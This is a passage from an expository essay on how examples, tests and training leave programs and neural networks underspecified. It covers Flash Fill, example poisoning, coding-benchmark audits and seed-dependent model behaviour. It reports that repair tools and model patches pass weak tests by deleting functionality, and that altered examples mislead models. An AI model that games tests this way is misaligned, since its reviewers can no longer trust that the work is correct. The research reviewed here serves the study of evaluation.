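With one example, the shortest program did worse than a random choice. Gulwani and Jain don't explain why, but the reason may be that in their small language, the program that always returns "1993" needs only one operation and fits the first row. A random choice avoids such programs at least some of the time. Two examples with different outputs rule out every program that consists of a single constant, which would explain why the shortest program then rises to 77.5%.

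Even if data follow simple rules, that may be a poor reason to choose the shortest program, because a program's length depends on what its language can express briefly. If constants were counted as one unit per character, "1993" would add more to a program's length. The learned ranking drew on information about what customers usually want, which helped most when there were few examples. Its lead over the shortest program fell from 67 percentage points with one example to 4 with four.

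Small differences in these results deserve little weight. Gulwani and Jain also report how often a correct program appeared among the top five, and some of those figures are lower than the figures for first place alone, which is impossible under their definition. They also tested programs only on the inputs listed for each task, so a program counted as correct might still fail on another input.

### Asking the user or asking a verifier

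Even a good ranking can put the wrong program first. *Synthesis with Abstract Examples* (Drachsler-Cohen, Shoham and Yahav) describes a manager who types messages in Excel to tell colleagues when to come to his office. Each message begins with a greeting such as "Hi Diane". During the third message, Flash Fill completes the rest of the column with a program that writes "H" followed by the second letter of the person's first name. The program fits everything the manager has typed, but it would greet a colleague named Robert with "Ho Robert". A preference for copying text over using constants, which is useful for extracting years, might have caused this mistake.

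A synthesizer can look for such cases by building several programs that fit the examples and running them on the remaining rows. A row on which two programs give different outputs is a distinguishing input. For the greetings, this is any name whose second letter is not "i", and for the years it is "64-67, 1995". The synthesizer shows the user such a row and asks for the correct output, which eliminates at least one of the two programs. Gulwani and Jain suggest choosing the row that is likely to separate most of the candidates. If each answer eliminated half of the candidates, eight answers would reduce 162 programs to one.

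If no distinguishing input exists, the remaining programs all compute the same function, so it doesn't matter which one the user gets. They could all still be wrong if the language can't express what the user wants. The current rows may also contain no distinguishing input even though later data will.

Another approach is to group the rows by pattern and ask the user to check one from each group. Gulwani and Jain's method divided a column of postal codes into groups such as "five digits" and "four digits". It put "S7K7K9" in its own group because the other Canadian codes had a space in the middle. A user who checked only the first few rows could easily miss that code.

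In each of these methods, the user gives or checks the output for one input at a time. Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues call this a membership question and contrast it with a validation question. To answer a validation question, one must say whether a program is correct on every input and, if it isn't, give a counterexample, which is an input on which it fails. Most users can't do this reliably, but a tool called a verifier often can if it has a formal specification. It tries to prove that the program meets the specification and looks for a counterexample.

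Counterexample-guided synthesis combines the two tools. Suppose we want a program that returns the larger of two numbers a and b. The specification requires the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The synthesizer starts with the input (5, 2) and proposes "return a", which is correct on that input. The verifier searches all pairs for a counterexample and finds (1, 3), where the program returns 1 although 3 is larger. The synthesizer adds this pair to its examples and proposes "return a if a is greater than b, otherwise return b". The verifier now proves that no counterexample exists, and the process ends.

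Only two examples were needed, but correctness is guaranteed because the verifier checked all pairs against the specification. Somebody must write that specification, and Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues note that it often doesn't exist. Without a specification or further assumptions about which programs are possible, the examples guarantee correctness only if they cover every input.

Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues propose a synthesizer that describes what a program does to a whole class of inputs, in a form the user can accept or reject. For the greetings, it would show that for any name with at least two letters, the message starts with "H" and the second letter of the name. The manager rejects this and supplies a counterexample. The next program starts every message with "Hi" and the full name, and the manager accepts its description. Since this description covers all inputs, the program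 is correct on all of them, provided the manager read it carefully. In experiments with the hardest set of tasks, the synthesizer needed to show three such descriptions on average before the user could reject a wrong program.

The method depends on the program's behavior having a short description. Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues say it works badly for multiplying two digits. A few patterns cover multiplication by one, but most of the description would be single examples such as "9 and 2 give 18".

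### How one altered example can change the program

*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, by Si and Zhang (2026), considers what happens when someone deliberately alters an example. Suppose a user wants the first word of each name and gives two examples, "Ada Lovelace" with the output "Ada" and "Grace Hopper" with the output "Grace". Someone else with access to the spreadsheet changes the second output to "Hopper". "Return the first word" now fits one example, and "return the second word" fits the other. If the synthesizer breaks the tie in favor of the second word, it returns "Turing" for "Alan Turing".

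Si and Zhang assume a synthesizer that returns the program with the fewest errors on the examples. It breaks ties by simplicity and then by a fixed order. Let p be the intended program, q a rival, and μ the number of examples on which p and q give different outputs. Only these examples can separate the two programs, since on every other example both are right or both are wrong. Before the attack, p makes no errors and q makes μ errors. If an attacker changes k of these μ outputs to the ones that q gives, p makes k errors and q makes μ − k. The rival has at least as good a fit as the intended program when

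μ − k ≤ k, or k ≥ μ/2.

If the number of changed outputs is exactly half of μ, the two programs tie, and the choice between them depends on simplicity and the fixed order. In the example with names, μ is 2, so changing one output produces a tie. If μ is 1, changing one output makes the rival program fit every example.

No deterministic synthesizer can fully solve this problem. The altered list, with "Ada" and "Hopper", is one change away from a correct list for "first word" and one change away from a correct list for "second word". The synthesizer must return the same program for the same list, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. The same is true whenever two programs differ on at most 2k of the examples and an attacker can change k.

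To test the argument, Si and Zhang built tasks with a known margin between the intended program and a rival. One well-chosen change misled the synthesizer on all 30 tasks with a margin of 1 but on none with a margin of 2 or 3, where two changes always misled it. Random typing errors never changed the result on the tasks with a margin of 1, and random changes about the same size as the deliberate one misled the synthesizer 6.5% of the time. On eight other tasks, made by hand, one deliberate change always misled it, while typing errors did so 10.3% of the time and random changes of similar size 16.7% of the time. A synthesizer that tolerates ordinary mistakes may therefore still be easy to attack.

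Tasks that Si and Zhang did not build themselves were harder to attack. They used string tasks from SyGuS, a public program synthesis competition. With three examples per task, one change misled the synthesizer on only 1 of 79 tasks, but two changes misled it on all 79. With five examples, two changes misled it on none of 66 tasks, and three misled it on all 66. These results match the formula if some rival disagrees with the intended program on every example, since an attacker then needs to change more than half of them. For attacks with two or three changes, Si and Zhang tried only two replacement outputs per example, so they may have missed successful two-change attacks on the five-example tasks. On Playgol, another collection of tasks, one change succeeded on 8 of the 141 tasks their language could handle.

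Their defence divides the examples into groups, builds a program from each group, and takes a vote among them. It counts programs that give the same outputs on a set of test inputs as votes for the same program. If the winner has v_1 votes and the runner-up v_2, an attacker who can change at most (v_1 − v_2 − 1)/2 votes, rounded down, can't change the winner. On the constructed tasks with a margin of 1, the defence returned the correct program every time. But on the SyGuS tasks with three examples, each group contained one example, and the winner was only about one vote ahead on average. An attacker who changed two examples controlled two of the three votes, and the defence failed on all 79 tasks.

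The defence also seems to help little against a single change on tasks from outside sources. On the SyGuS tasks with three examples, the synthesizer was correct on 98.7% of tasks with or without the defence. On Playgol, the defence recovered the intended outputs on 129 of 141 tasks, but without it the attack harmed only 8. Dividing a small set of examples makes each program less certain, which may cancel the benefit of the vote. Si and Zhang conclude that a synthesizer should sometimes report that the examples are ambiguous instead of returning a program.

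Correct examples can also leave a margin of zero. In the four-bit table, "exactly one" and "at least one" agree on all twelve examples, so the wrong rule can be chosen even if no example is altered. Repeating those examples would not increase the margin.

### When tests stand in for a specification

Programmers meet the same problem when they judge code by its tests. A test usually checks the output for one input, so a set of tests resembles a set of examples. Automated program repair tools try many changes to a faulty program until one makes it pass all the tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call such a change a plausible patch, and call it correct only if the program then does what it should on every input it is meant to handle.

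Early repair tools often returned patches that were plausible but incorrect. According to Wu and colleagues, Qi and colleagues reran such patches and found some that passed the tests but broke other functions. *RoboBugBench* (2026), reviewing earlier research, notes that these patches typically deleted functionality. If a feature causes a failure and no test requires the feature to work, deleting it is an easy way to pass. Some test set-ups made this even easier, including one in which the patched PHP interpreter helped check its own test results.

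Wu and colleagues also describe a study by Long and Rinard, who found that plausible but incorrect patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When tools that accepted an early plausible patch were allowed to consider more kinds of patches, they found fewer correct repairs. Smith and colleagues used one set of tests to guide the repair of small programs and an independent set to judge the results. Better guiding tests led to better results on the independent ones. Patches by novice programmers had the same problem as those by the tools, so the problem isn't limited to automated repair.

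Similar tests now measure how well language models write code. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a description of a real software problem and the code in which it occurred. The model writes a patch without seeing the tests. The patch must pass tests that the original code failed and tests that check whether other functions still work. After engineers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks, OpenAI selected 500 in 2024 to form SWE-bench Verified.

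*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two ways in which a wrong patch can pass. The tests may never run some of the code that the patch affects, or they may run it without checking the behavior that matters. Its method generates wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests that reject them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that on the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed, and every submission changed its place in the ranking. *RoboBugBench* collects similar findings from other studies. At least one incorrect patch can pass on 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In another study, 29.6% of the patches counted as successful behaved differently from the human-written reference patch. Two correct patches may behave differently where the requirement leaves a choice, so this figure is not an error rate.

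*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) provides formal specifications for all 500 tasks. In one task, plotting software cut off parts of a graph because it calculated the graph's edges from too few points. The specification requires a rectangle that contains every point and has at least one point on each side. Without the second condition, a rectangle a thousand times too large would be acceptable. Among Claude Opus 4.8's patches that passed every hidden test, about a quarter had counterexamples.

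Giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85.0% to 95.1%. Asking it to write its own specification brought no improvement, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. The most common fault was covering only part of the required behavior. Ma and colleagues built the correct specifications with access to the reference patches and hidden tests, so some of the improvement may come from details missing from the task descriptions.

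Tests can also be too strict. A specification for square roots can accept any sufficiently close answer, but a test that compares the result with one stored answer rejects all the others. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the whole set. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set because the audit covered only tasks that models often failed.

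In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for a task about diagrams of Python code imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description did not request. One such task came from a patch that fixed three problems in a mathematical function, and its tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

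Some models passed such tests anyway. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 did so on a task whose tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software might have introduced this parameter. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce original patches or exact details of descriptions for some tasks, which suggests that its training data had included them. A higher score may therefore show that a model had been trained on the missing information.

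OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and audited it later in 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are faulty. AI agents supervised by researchers identified 200 faulty tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. Most of the faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, or tests too weak to detect an incomplete solution. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presented a revised version with 642 tasks, with some of the faulty tasks repaired and others removed.

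Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests can detect more wrong patches but can also reject more correct ones. To tell correct patches from wrong ones, someone has to decide what the program should do.

### What language models have changed

Researchers applied neural networks to programming by example before the current language models appeared. Few real tasks were available for training, so they generated random programs and ran them to obtain examples. Suh and Timen (2020) report in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* that an early network by Parisotto and colleagues solved 97% of such artificial tasks but only 38% of 238 real ones. A later network by Devlin and colleagues solved 92% of the same real tasks.

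These synthesizers are incompletely specified in two ways. Many programs can fit the user's examples, which Clymo, Manukian and colleagues (2019) discuss as "program aliasing" in *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example*. The training tasks also don't determine how the network will choose among programs when a user's task is unlike them. Clymo and colleagues used a solver to find examples that made programs behave in more varied ways. Fewer programs fit these examples, and networks trained on the examples did better on unfamiliar data.

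The second problem is still easy to produce in small networks. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) trained networks to infer from examples how far a sequence had been shifted, using shifts of one to five places. A network that received the examples as part of its input solved all new tasks with shifts in that range and none with shifts of six to ten. Adjusting the network's weights to each new set of examples did not help. Macfarlane and colleagues report better results with a network that learns its own small set of operations and searches for combinations of them, much as a conventional synthesizer searches a language that people designed.

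Large language models are first trained on a great deal of text and code that people wrote. In a 2024 paper, Li and Ellis examined whether such models had solved programming by example. They found that the models did poorly without further training and much better with it, as long as the test tasks resembled the new training tasks. Newer models have since done well on at least some simple tasks without further training. Si and Zhang gave several models 20 tasks, each as a prompt with examples. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got all 20 right, but got all 20 wrong after one example in each prompt was altered.

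The tasks behind this second result had a margin of 1, so after the change the wrong rule fitted every example and the intended rule did not. A careful person with the same examples would probably have given the same answers, so the result is weak evidence about whether the models are careless. Si and Zhang present this experiment only as a check that the effect occurs outside their own synthesizer.

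Language models can write programs in a general language such as Python, so designers no longer need to create a small language for each kind of task. Users can also explain in words what the examples leave open, a combination Gulwani and Jain had suggested before such models were available. But a general language allows many more programs that fit the examples, and the choice among them now depends on the model's training rather than on a ranking that designers can inspect. In Si and Zhang's experiment, the models returned only answers, so there was no program to read.

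### How far the parallel with neural networks goes

In both programming by example and neural networks, many functions fit the examples, and a preference decides among them. This preference can matter a lot. In Gulwani and Jain's results, one ranking put the correct program first on 2.4% of tasks and another did so on 69.2%, given the same single example for each task.

The remedies depend on features that most neural networks lack. A Flash Fill program is short enough to read, so a user can notice that it builds "Hi" using the second letter of somebody's name. The language is small enough for a synthesizer to build several candidate programs and find inputs on which they differ. A neural network has far too many possible weight settings for anyone to list the ones that fit the examples, and reading the weights wouldn't tell a user what the network does with a new input.

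Gulwani and Jain recommend programming by example for simple, well-defined tasks on which a program should be right for every valid input, and machine learning for more complex tasks where some errors are acceptable. A spreadsheet user who sees two possible outputs for a row usually knows which is correct, and with enough such answers a synthesizer can often find the intended program. More answers would not produce a program that recognizes pedestrians, because no small language of the kind a synthesizer searches contains one.

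A synthesizer with three exact examples can go wrong because of one altered output, but a training set with thousands of examples is not necessarily much safer, because only examples on which two functions disagree can distinguish them. The counting network that could not return seven was trained on lists in which no value appeared seven times, so no training example distinguished counting correctly from counting correctly only up to six.

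## How training chooses among the functions that fit

A program synthesizer can rank the programs that fit its examples using a formula that its designers can inspect. Nobody writes such a formula for a neural network, but training still produces one function out of the many that fit. The choice depends on how the weights are adjusted, their starting values, and the network's architecture. Even a model with two weights can show this.

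### Gradient descent with two weights

Suppose a machine has two sensors with readings a and b, and a model computes w_1·a + w_2·b. The training set contains one example, the input (1, 1) with the correct output 2. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits this example perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). More examples in which both sensors give the same reading, and the correct output is twice that reading, would not rule out any of these pairs.

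Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Let e be the output minus the correct output. If we measure the error as e²/2, each step subtracts η·e·a from w_1 and η·e·b from w_2, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose we start from (0, 0) with η = 0.25. The output is 0 and e is −2, so both weights rise by 0.5. At (0.5, 0.5) the output is 1 and e is −1, so both weights rise by 0.25. Each step halves the remaining difference, and the weights approach (1, 1).

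Because the two readings are equal in the example, every step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Weights that start equal therefore stay equal, whether or not both sensors are useful. If the second sensor later fails and reads 0, the input becomes (1, 0). The weights (1, 1) then give 1, (2, 0) give 2, and (0, 2) give 0. If the first sensor still works, the correct output is 2, so gradient descent has produced a model that returns half the correct value, although the weights (2, 0) also fitted the example and would have been right.

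Developers usually start from small random weights instead of zeros. In this example the steps never change the difference between the two weights, so a start at (0.1, −0.1) leads to (1.1, 0.9) and a start at (−0.1, 0.1) leads to (0.9, 1.1). Both models output 2 on (1, 1), but on (1, 0) the first outputs 1.1 and the second 0.9, and longer training doesn't reduce this gap.

### The shortest solution

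The weights (1, 1) have the smallest sum of squares of any pair that fits. Their sum is 2, while (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have a sum of 4. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, derive the general result for linear models, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Let x_1, …, x_n be the inputs in the training set. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of these inputs to the weights, so a run that starts from zero must end at weights of the form

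w = α_1·x_1 + … + α_n·x_n.

Any other weights that fit the examples have the form w + v, where v contributes nothing to the output on any training input. So v is at right angles to every x_i, and therefore to w. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of w + v is the squared length of w plus that of v, so w is the shortest solution. It is called the minimum-norm solution because "norm" is the mathematical term for length.

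This preference depends on how the inputs are expressed. If the second sensor reports in a unit ten times smaller, the same example becomes (1, 10), and gradient descent from zero approaches weights of about (0.02, 0.198). The second sensor then contributes 1.98 of the output and the first 0.02. The model now relies almost entirely on the second sensor, even though the example contains the same information as before.

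A solution with a smaller norm isn't necessarily better either. Zhang and colleagues used a linear method to fit the training labels of a standard collection of handwritten digits exactly, and it got 1.2% of new digits wrong. After they processed the images with a standard filter, the error rate fell to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. They call the minimum norm "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

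### Networks that can fit random labels

This derivation doesn't apply to deep networks, because their outputs are not weighted sums of their inputs. Which function gradient descent chose would matter less if deep networks could represent only sensible ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained ordinary networks without changing the settings. A network with about 1.65 million weights matched all 50,000 random labels, but it classified only 9.78% of new photographs correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also matched every training label, and it classified 85.75% of new photographs correctly.

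In a larger experiment, a network matched 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Networks also fitted the labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise. Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on true ones.

The functions that fit the true labels must include some very poor ones. A developer could find one by training a network on both the correctly labelled training photographs and the test photographs with random labels. If the network fitted both, it would be perfect on the training set and no better than guessing on the test set. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a network, so something must lead it to a different function.

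Developers can deliberately add preferences by penalising large weights (weight decay) or adding altered copies of the training images (data augmentation). Using both raised the accuracy of the network above on new photographs from 85.75% to 89.05%. On the collection with 1,000 classes, removing all such measures reduced accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% that guessing would give.

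The way the network is built can make a bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues also trained a plainer network, in which every unit in a layer is connected to every unit in the next. It had slightly more weights than the other network and also fitted all 50,000 true labels, but it was right on only 52.39% of new photographs, 33 percentage points below the other network. The better network was convolutional, which means it applies the same small filters all over the image. This builds in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears.

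A larger choice of functions does not always increase the error on new inputs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews a finding by Belkin and colleagues, who trained models of increasing size. The error on new inputs fell, then rose until the models were just large enough to fit the whole training set. In still larger models, the error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. These models could fit the examples in more ways, but training chose functions that had lower error on new inputs.

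### Explanations that appeal to simplicity

A common explanation is that training favours the simplest of the functions that fit, and there is a fair amount of evidence that it does. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) summarises several earlier findings, including one by Rahaman and colleagues that networks learn functions whose output changes slowly with the input before they learn ones that change rapidly. Much of the evidence comes from partly artificial data, because it is hard to identify separate features in real photographs, and harder still to say which are simple. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the bias rigorously and establishes it for networks with a single layer between input and output, though current networks have many more.

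Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training may have such a preference, but argue that it doesn't yet explain why networks do well on new inputs. The theorems of learning theory limit the error when a class of functions is small or inflexible, even if every function in the class is complicated. A class of simple-looking functions can also be extremely flexible. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but for a suitable set of inputs of any size, some value of α produces any desired pattern of positive and negative outputs.

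How simple a function is also depends on the language used to describe it, as it does for a synthesizer's programs. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to its accuracy on new inputs. They argue that without such a theorem, appealing to "simplicity" presents a substantive assumption about the world as if it were an ordinary rule of method.

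Goldblum and colleagues calculated limits on networks' error from the lengths of the networks' descriptions. Such limits hold for any code fixed before the data arrive, because no code can give short descriptions to more than a few functions. A code that gave its shortest descriptions to very complicated functions would produce equally valid limits, so the limits alone don't justify preferring simple functions. Limits from such a code would rarely be useful, though, since trained networks would seldom have short descriptions in it. The evidence that real labels can be compressed with ordinary codes therefore provides part of the justification that Sterkenburg and colleagues want, as an empirical claim about the tasks people care about.

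### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data in which several features each determined the correct label. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier would need to use that feature alone. In one data set, the simplest feature needed only one piece because a single threshold separated the two classes, while in each of the other features the classes alternated in five bands. A network could have used any of these features or combined them.

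Shah and colleagues tested which features the trained networks used by randomising some of them and measuring how well the networks still separated the two classes, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they randomised the simplest feature, but stayed at 1.0 when they randomised all the others. The networks had used only the simplest feature, even though each complex feature also predicted the class perfectly during training. This happened with three types of network, and adding further complex features made no difference.

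If the simple feature later stops working, such a network performs at chance, even though its other inputs still contain the answer. The two-weight model, by contrast, relied on both sensors. It is less clear whether networks trained on natural data depend this heavily on the simplest feature, because Shah and colleagues designed their features to differ sharply in complexity.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in a more recent experiment on images. Each image showed three coloured digits, and the hue of the ink varied with the size of the digit. The intended rule used the digits' shapes. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out ones. Khanzadeh and colleagues then edited one digit at a time, producing combinations of shape and hue that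 never occurred in the original source. The networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of these edits, the same rate as for a rule that used only hue.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that more images from the same source cannot solve this problem. Suppose two rules agree on everything the source can produce but disagree on a fraction r of the possible edits. Wherever they disagree, any function a learner returns must differ from at least one of them. Its error rates against the two rules therefore add up to at least r, so at least one is r/2 or more. Because the examples fit both rules, no learner can be guaranteed an error rate below r/2 on the edits, however many examples it sees.

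A preference for simple functions can also cause harm without a misleading feature like the ink. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* reports that a network may do worse on one group than another because that group's examples are more complex for the network, even when the training set contains equal numbers from both.

### Underspecification

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the networks consistently relied on the same feature. In other cases, the result of training depends on details that nobody regards as important, such as the random starting weights for the two sensors. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied such cases in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first circulated in 2020). They call the full procedure for training and checking a model a pipeline, and they call a pipeline underspecified if it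 can return many different models that do equally well on held-out tests. If these models behave differently in use, the held-out results give no reason to choose one over another.

Underspecification in this technical sense is narrower than incomplete specification. A pipeline that always starts the two-sensor model with weights (0, 0) always returns weights (1, 1), so it is not underspecified, but its one example leaves the correct output for the input (1, 0) open. A pipeline that starts from random weights is both incompletely specified and underspecified.

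D'Amour and colleagues begin with an example from epidemiology that needs no neural network. In a standard epidemic model, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β and stays infectious for an average of D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. Both β = 0.45 with D = 4 and β = 0.30 with D = 10 give growth of 0.2 per day, but about 12% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues used gradient descent to fit such a model to the early part of a simulated epidemic, the predicted course of the epidemic depended on the initial parameter values.

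D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified kind of network called a random-feature model, which computes many fixed random functions of the input. Training sets only the weights used to add them up. With enough of these functions, models with different random functions had nearly the same error on inputs from the same source as the training data. But the researchers could choose a shift in the inputs that roughly tripled one model's error and affected the others less.

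Their genetic example resembles the two sensors. Neighbouring variants in the genome tend to be inherited together, so within one population they carry almost the same information, and a predictor can use any one of them. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye from the data of British participants, each with a different random choice among such interchangeable variants. The predictors did about equally well on other British participants but varied more on participants of other ancestries, who inherit the variants in different combinations. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. The British test would therefore be of little help in choosing the best predictor for people of other ancestries.

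### Models that differ only in their random seed

Most of the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues changed only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order in which training presents the examples. The researchers trained several copies of a model with different seeds and confirmed that the copies did about equally well on a held-out test. They then ran stress tests, which check a particular behavior that the held-out test does not.

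*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment with fifty copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, all trained on the same photographs. The copies did almost equally well on ordinary test photographs. On test photographs that had been pixelated, blurred or otherwise degraded, the differences between copies were in some cases orders of magnitude larger. A copy that did well on one kind of degraded image did not necessarily do well on another. The pattern persisted in a larger model first trained on 300 million images.

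The medical experiments gave more mixed results. Models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than their ordinary test scores would suggest. For skin conditions, D'Amour and colleagues compared the accuracy of ten models on patients with different skin types. The models differed more within some skin types than overall, but small groups produce larger differences by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the skin types among the patients many times and counted how often the shuffled groups showed as much variation as the real ones. This happened often for three of the four skin types, but in only 3% of shuffles for the fourth, which had 798 patients. If the four tests were independent, at least one result that extreme would occur by chance in about 11% of such studies. The researchers describe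 the finding as exploratory, and it is weak evidence by itself.

The language experiments are more convincing. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, from scratch five times with different seeds. They then trained each version further on particular tasks, twenty times on each, which gave 100 models per task. The tasks included scoring how similar two sentences are in meaning and deciding which of two people a pronoun refers to.

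The stress tests measured how much the models relied on associations between gender and occupation. For the similarity task, D'Amour and colleagues paired "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" with sentences such as "a doctor is walking", then compared the similarity scores. The scores should be equal for every occupation. The researchers calculated how closely the gap between them followed the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States.

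| Task | Result on the ordinary test | Correlation of gender gap with employment figures |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | correlation with human scores of 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pronouns | accuracy of 96.0% to 96.5% | 0.26 to 0.51 |

For pronouns, earlier research had found correlations between 0.31 and 0.55 among systems of different types. Changing only the seed therefore produced about as wide a range as changing the whole design. A model's score on the ordinary test hardly predicted how much it relied on gender, with rank correlations of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. Part of the difference between models came from BERT's initial training, since models built on the same version tended to resemble each other. A developer who downloads one published version gets whatever associations its seed happened to produce.

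The five versions also differed before any further training. On StereoSet, a test of whether a language model prefers stereotyped sentences to equally sensible alternatives, their overall scores spanned 3.35 points. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the test's public ranking at the time, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. On a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, all 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on a standard test, but their scores varied widely on sentences written to expose reliance on superficial rules.

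D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The models differed in how much they relied on the patient's physical condition versus signs of how the hospital was operating. The seed did not change the data or the training objective in any of these experiments.

### Underspecified and structural failures

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures due to underspecification from structural failures. Suppose a hospital puts its sickest patients in one ward, and a model predicts which patients will deteriorate. If the recorded symptoms are enough to get the best possible score on the held-out test, a model that ignores the ward can score as well as one that uses it. The test can't distinguish these models, so training may produce the one that uses the ward, which fails when the hospital reorganises its wards. This failure is due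 to underspecification. If the ward instead provides information that the recorded symptoms lack, a model that ignores it will score worse. Training then favours the model that uses the ward, and its later failure is structural.

In the first case, developers can add a requirement without lowering the model's score on the held-out test. In the second, they have to accept a lower score, change the data, or change what the model is trained to predict.

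A large spread between seeds is evidence of underspecification, because a structural failure would tend to affect every model from the pipeline similarly. The absence of a spread is harder to interpret, because a preference shared by every run can make an avoidable failure look structural. For example, all of Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the simplest feature, although other features would also have given perfect scores.

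The gender results probably involve both kinds of failure, or at least both a shared preference and chance. The weakest correlation was 0.3 among the similarity models and 0.26 among the pronoun models. Changing the seed altered how much a model relied on stereotypes, but none of the 200 models avoided them altogether. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that an accurate model doesn't need strong gender associations. Their results support this, but don't show whether such a model could do without any.

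A more direct check is to train a model that must meet the missing requirement and see whether its ordinary score falls. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, did this with the records of 85,432 patients treated for prostate cancer. The models predicted whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. Doctors expect that, other things being equal, a later stage of cancer never raises the predicted chance of survival. A neural network and a model built from decision trees both broke this rule, in different ways, although they were trained on the same data.

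Vallon and colleagues asked clinicians which such rules should hold, trained decision-tree models that had to follow them, and reported no loss of performance. This suggests that acceptable models had been available all along and that underspecification caused the original failure. They acknowledge that noise or bias in how the patients were selected might also have contributed. These could have produced misleading patterns in the data, but evidently models could score well without them.

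### How much the differences between models matter

Some of the variation between seeds may come from small test sets. A score on 100 inputs can be off by several percentage points, so two models may appear to differ when neither is better.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) raises this problem for medical imaging. In the reports they collected, the standard deviation of scores between seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 on scales that run to 1. In their simulations, a standard deviation of 0.01 made claims of a one-point improvement unreliable regardless of the size of the test. A researcher would need a difference of more than three points to be confident that a new method was better. But the reports came from test sets of 16 to 188 cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect the overall variation to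 be smaller on larger sets. They think the variation within particular groups of patients may remain substantial, which would agree with the pattern D'Amour and colleagues found.

Models with exactly the same accuracy on a very large test can still treat individuals differently. If two models each make the wrong decision about 5% of loan applicants, they may make the same errors, or they may disagree about as many as 10% of the applicants. One model may reject an applicant whom the other accepts because the two were trained with different random seeds. Researchers call such conflicts between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity. These conflicts can occur on familiar inputs, and average accuracy does not reveal them.

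In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) argues that this is especially serious when people treat a model's output as a measurement. Her example is two thermometers that calculate temperature with learned models. Both have a low average error, but the difference between their readings changes with the temperature. Engineers would not dismiss this pattern as noise, because it suggests that the devices measure different things. The usual checks examine one model at a time, so they can't reveal such differences. She proposes comparing models from several training runs and treating the output as a measurement only if they agree.

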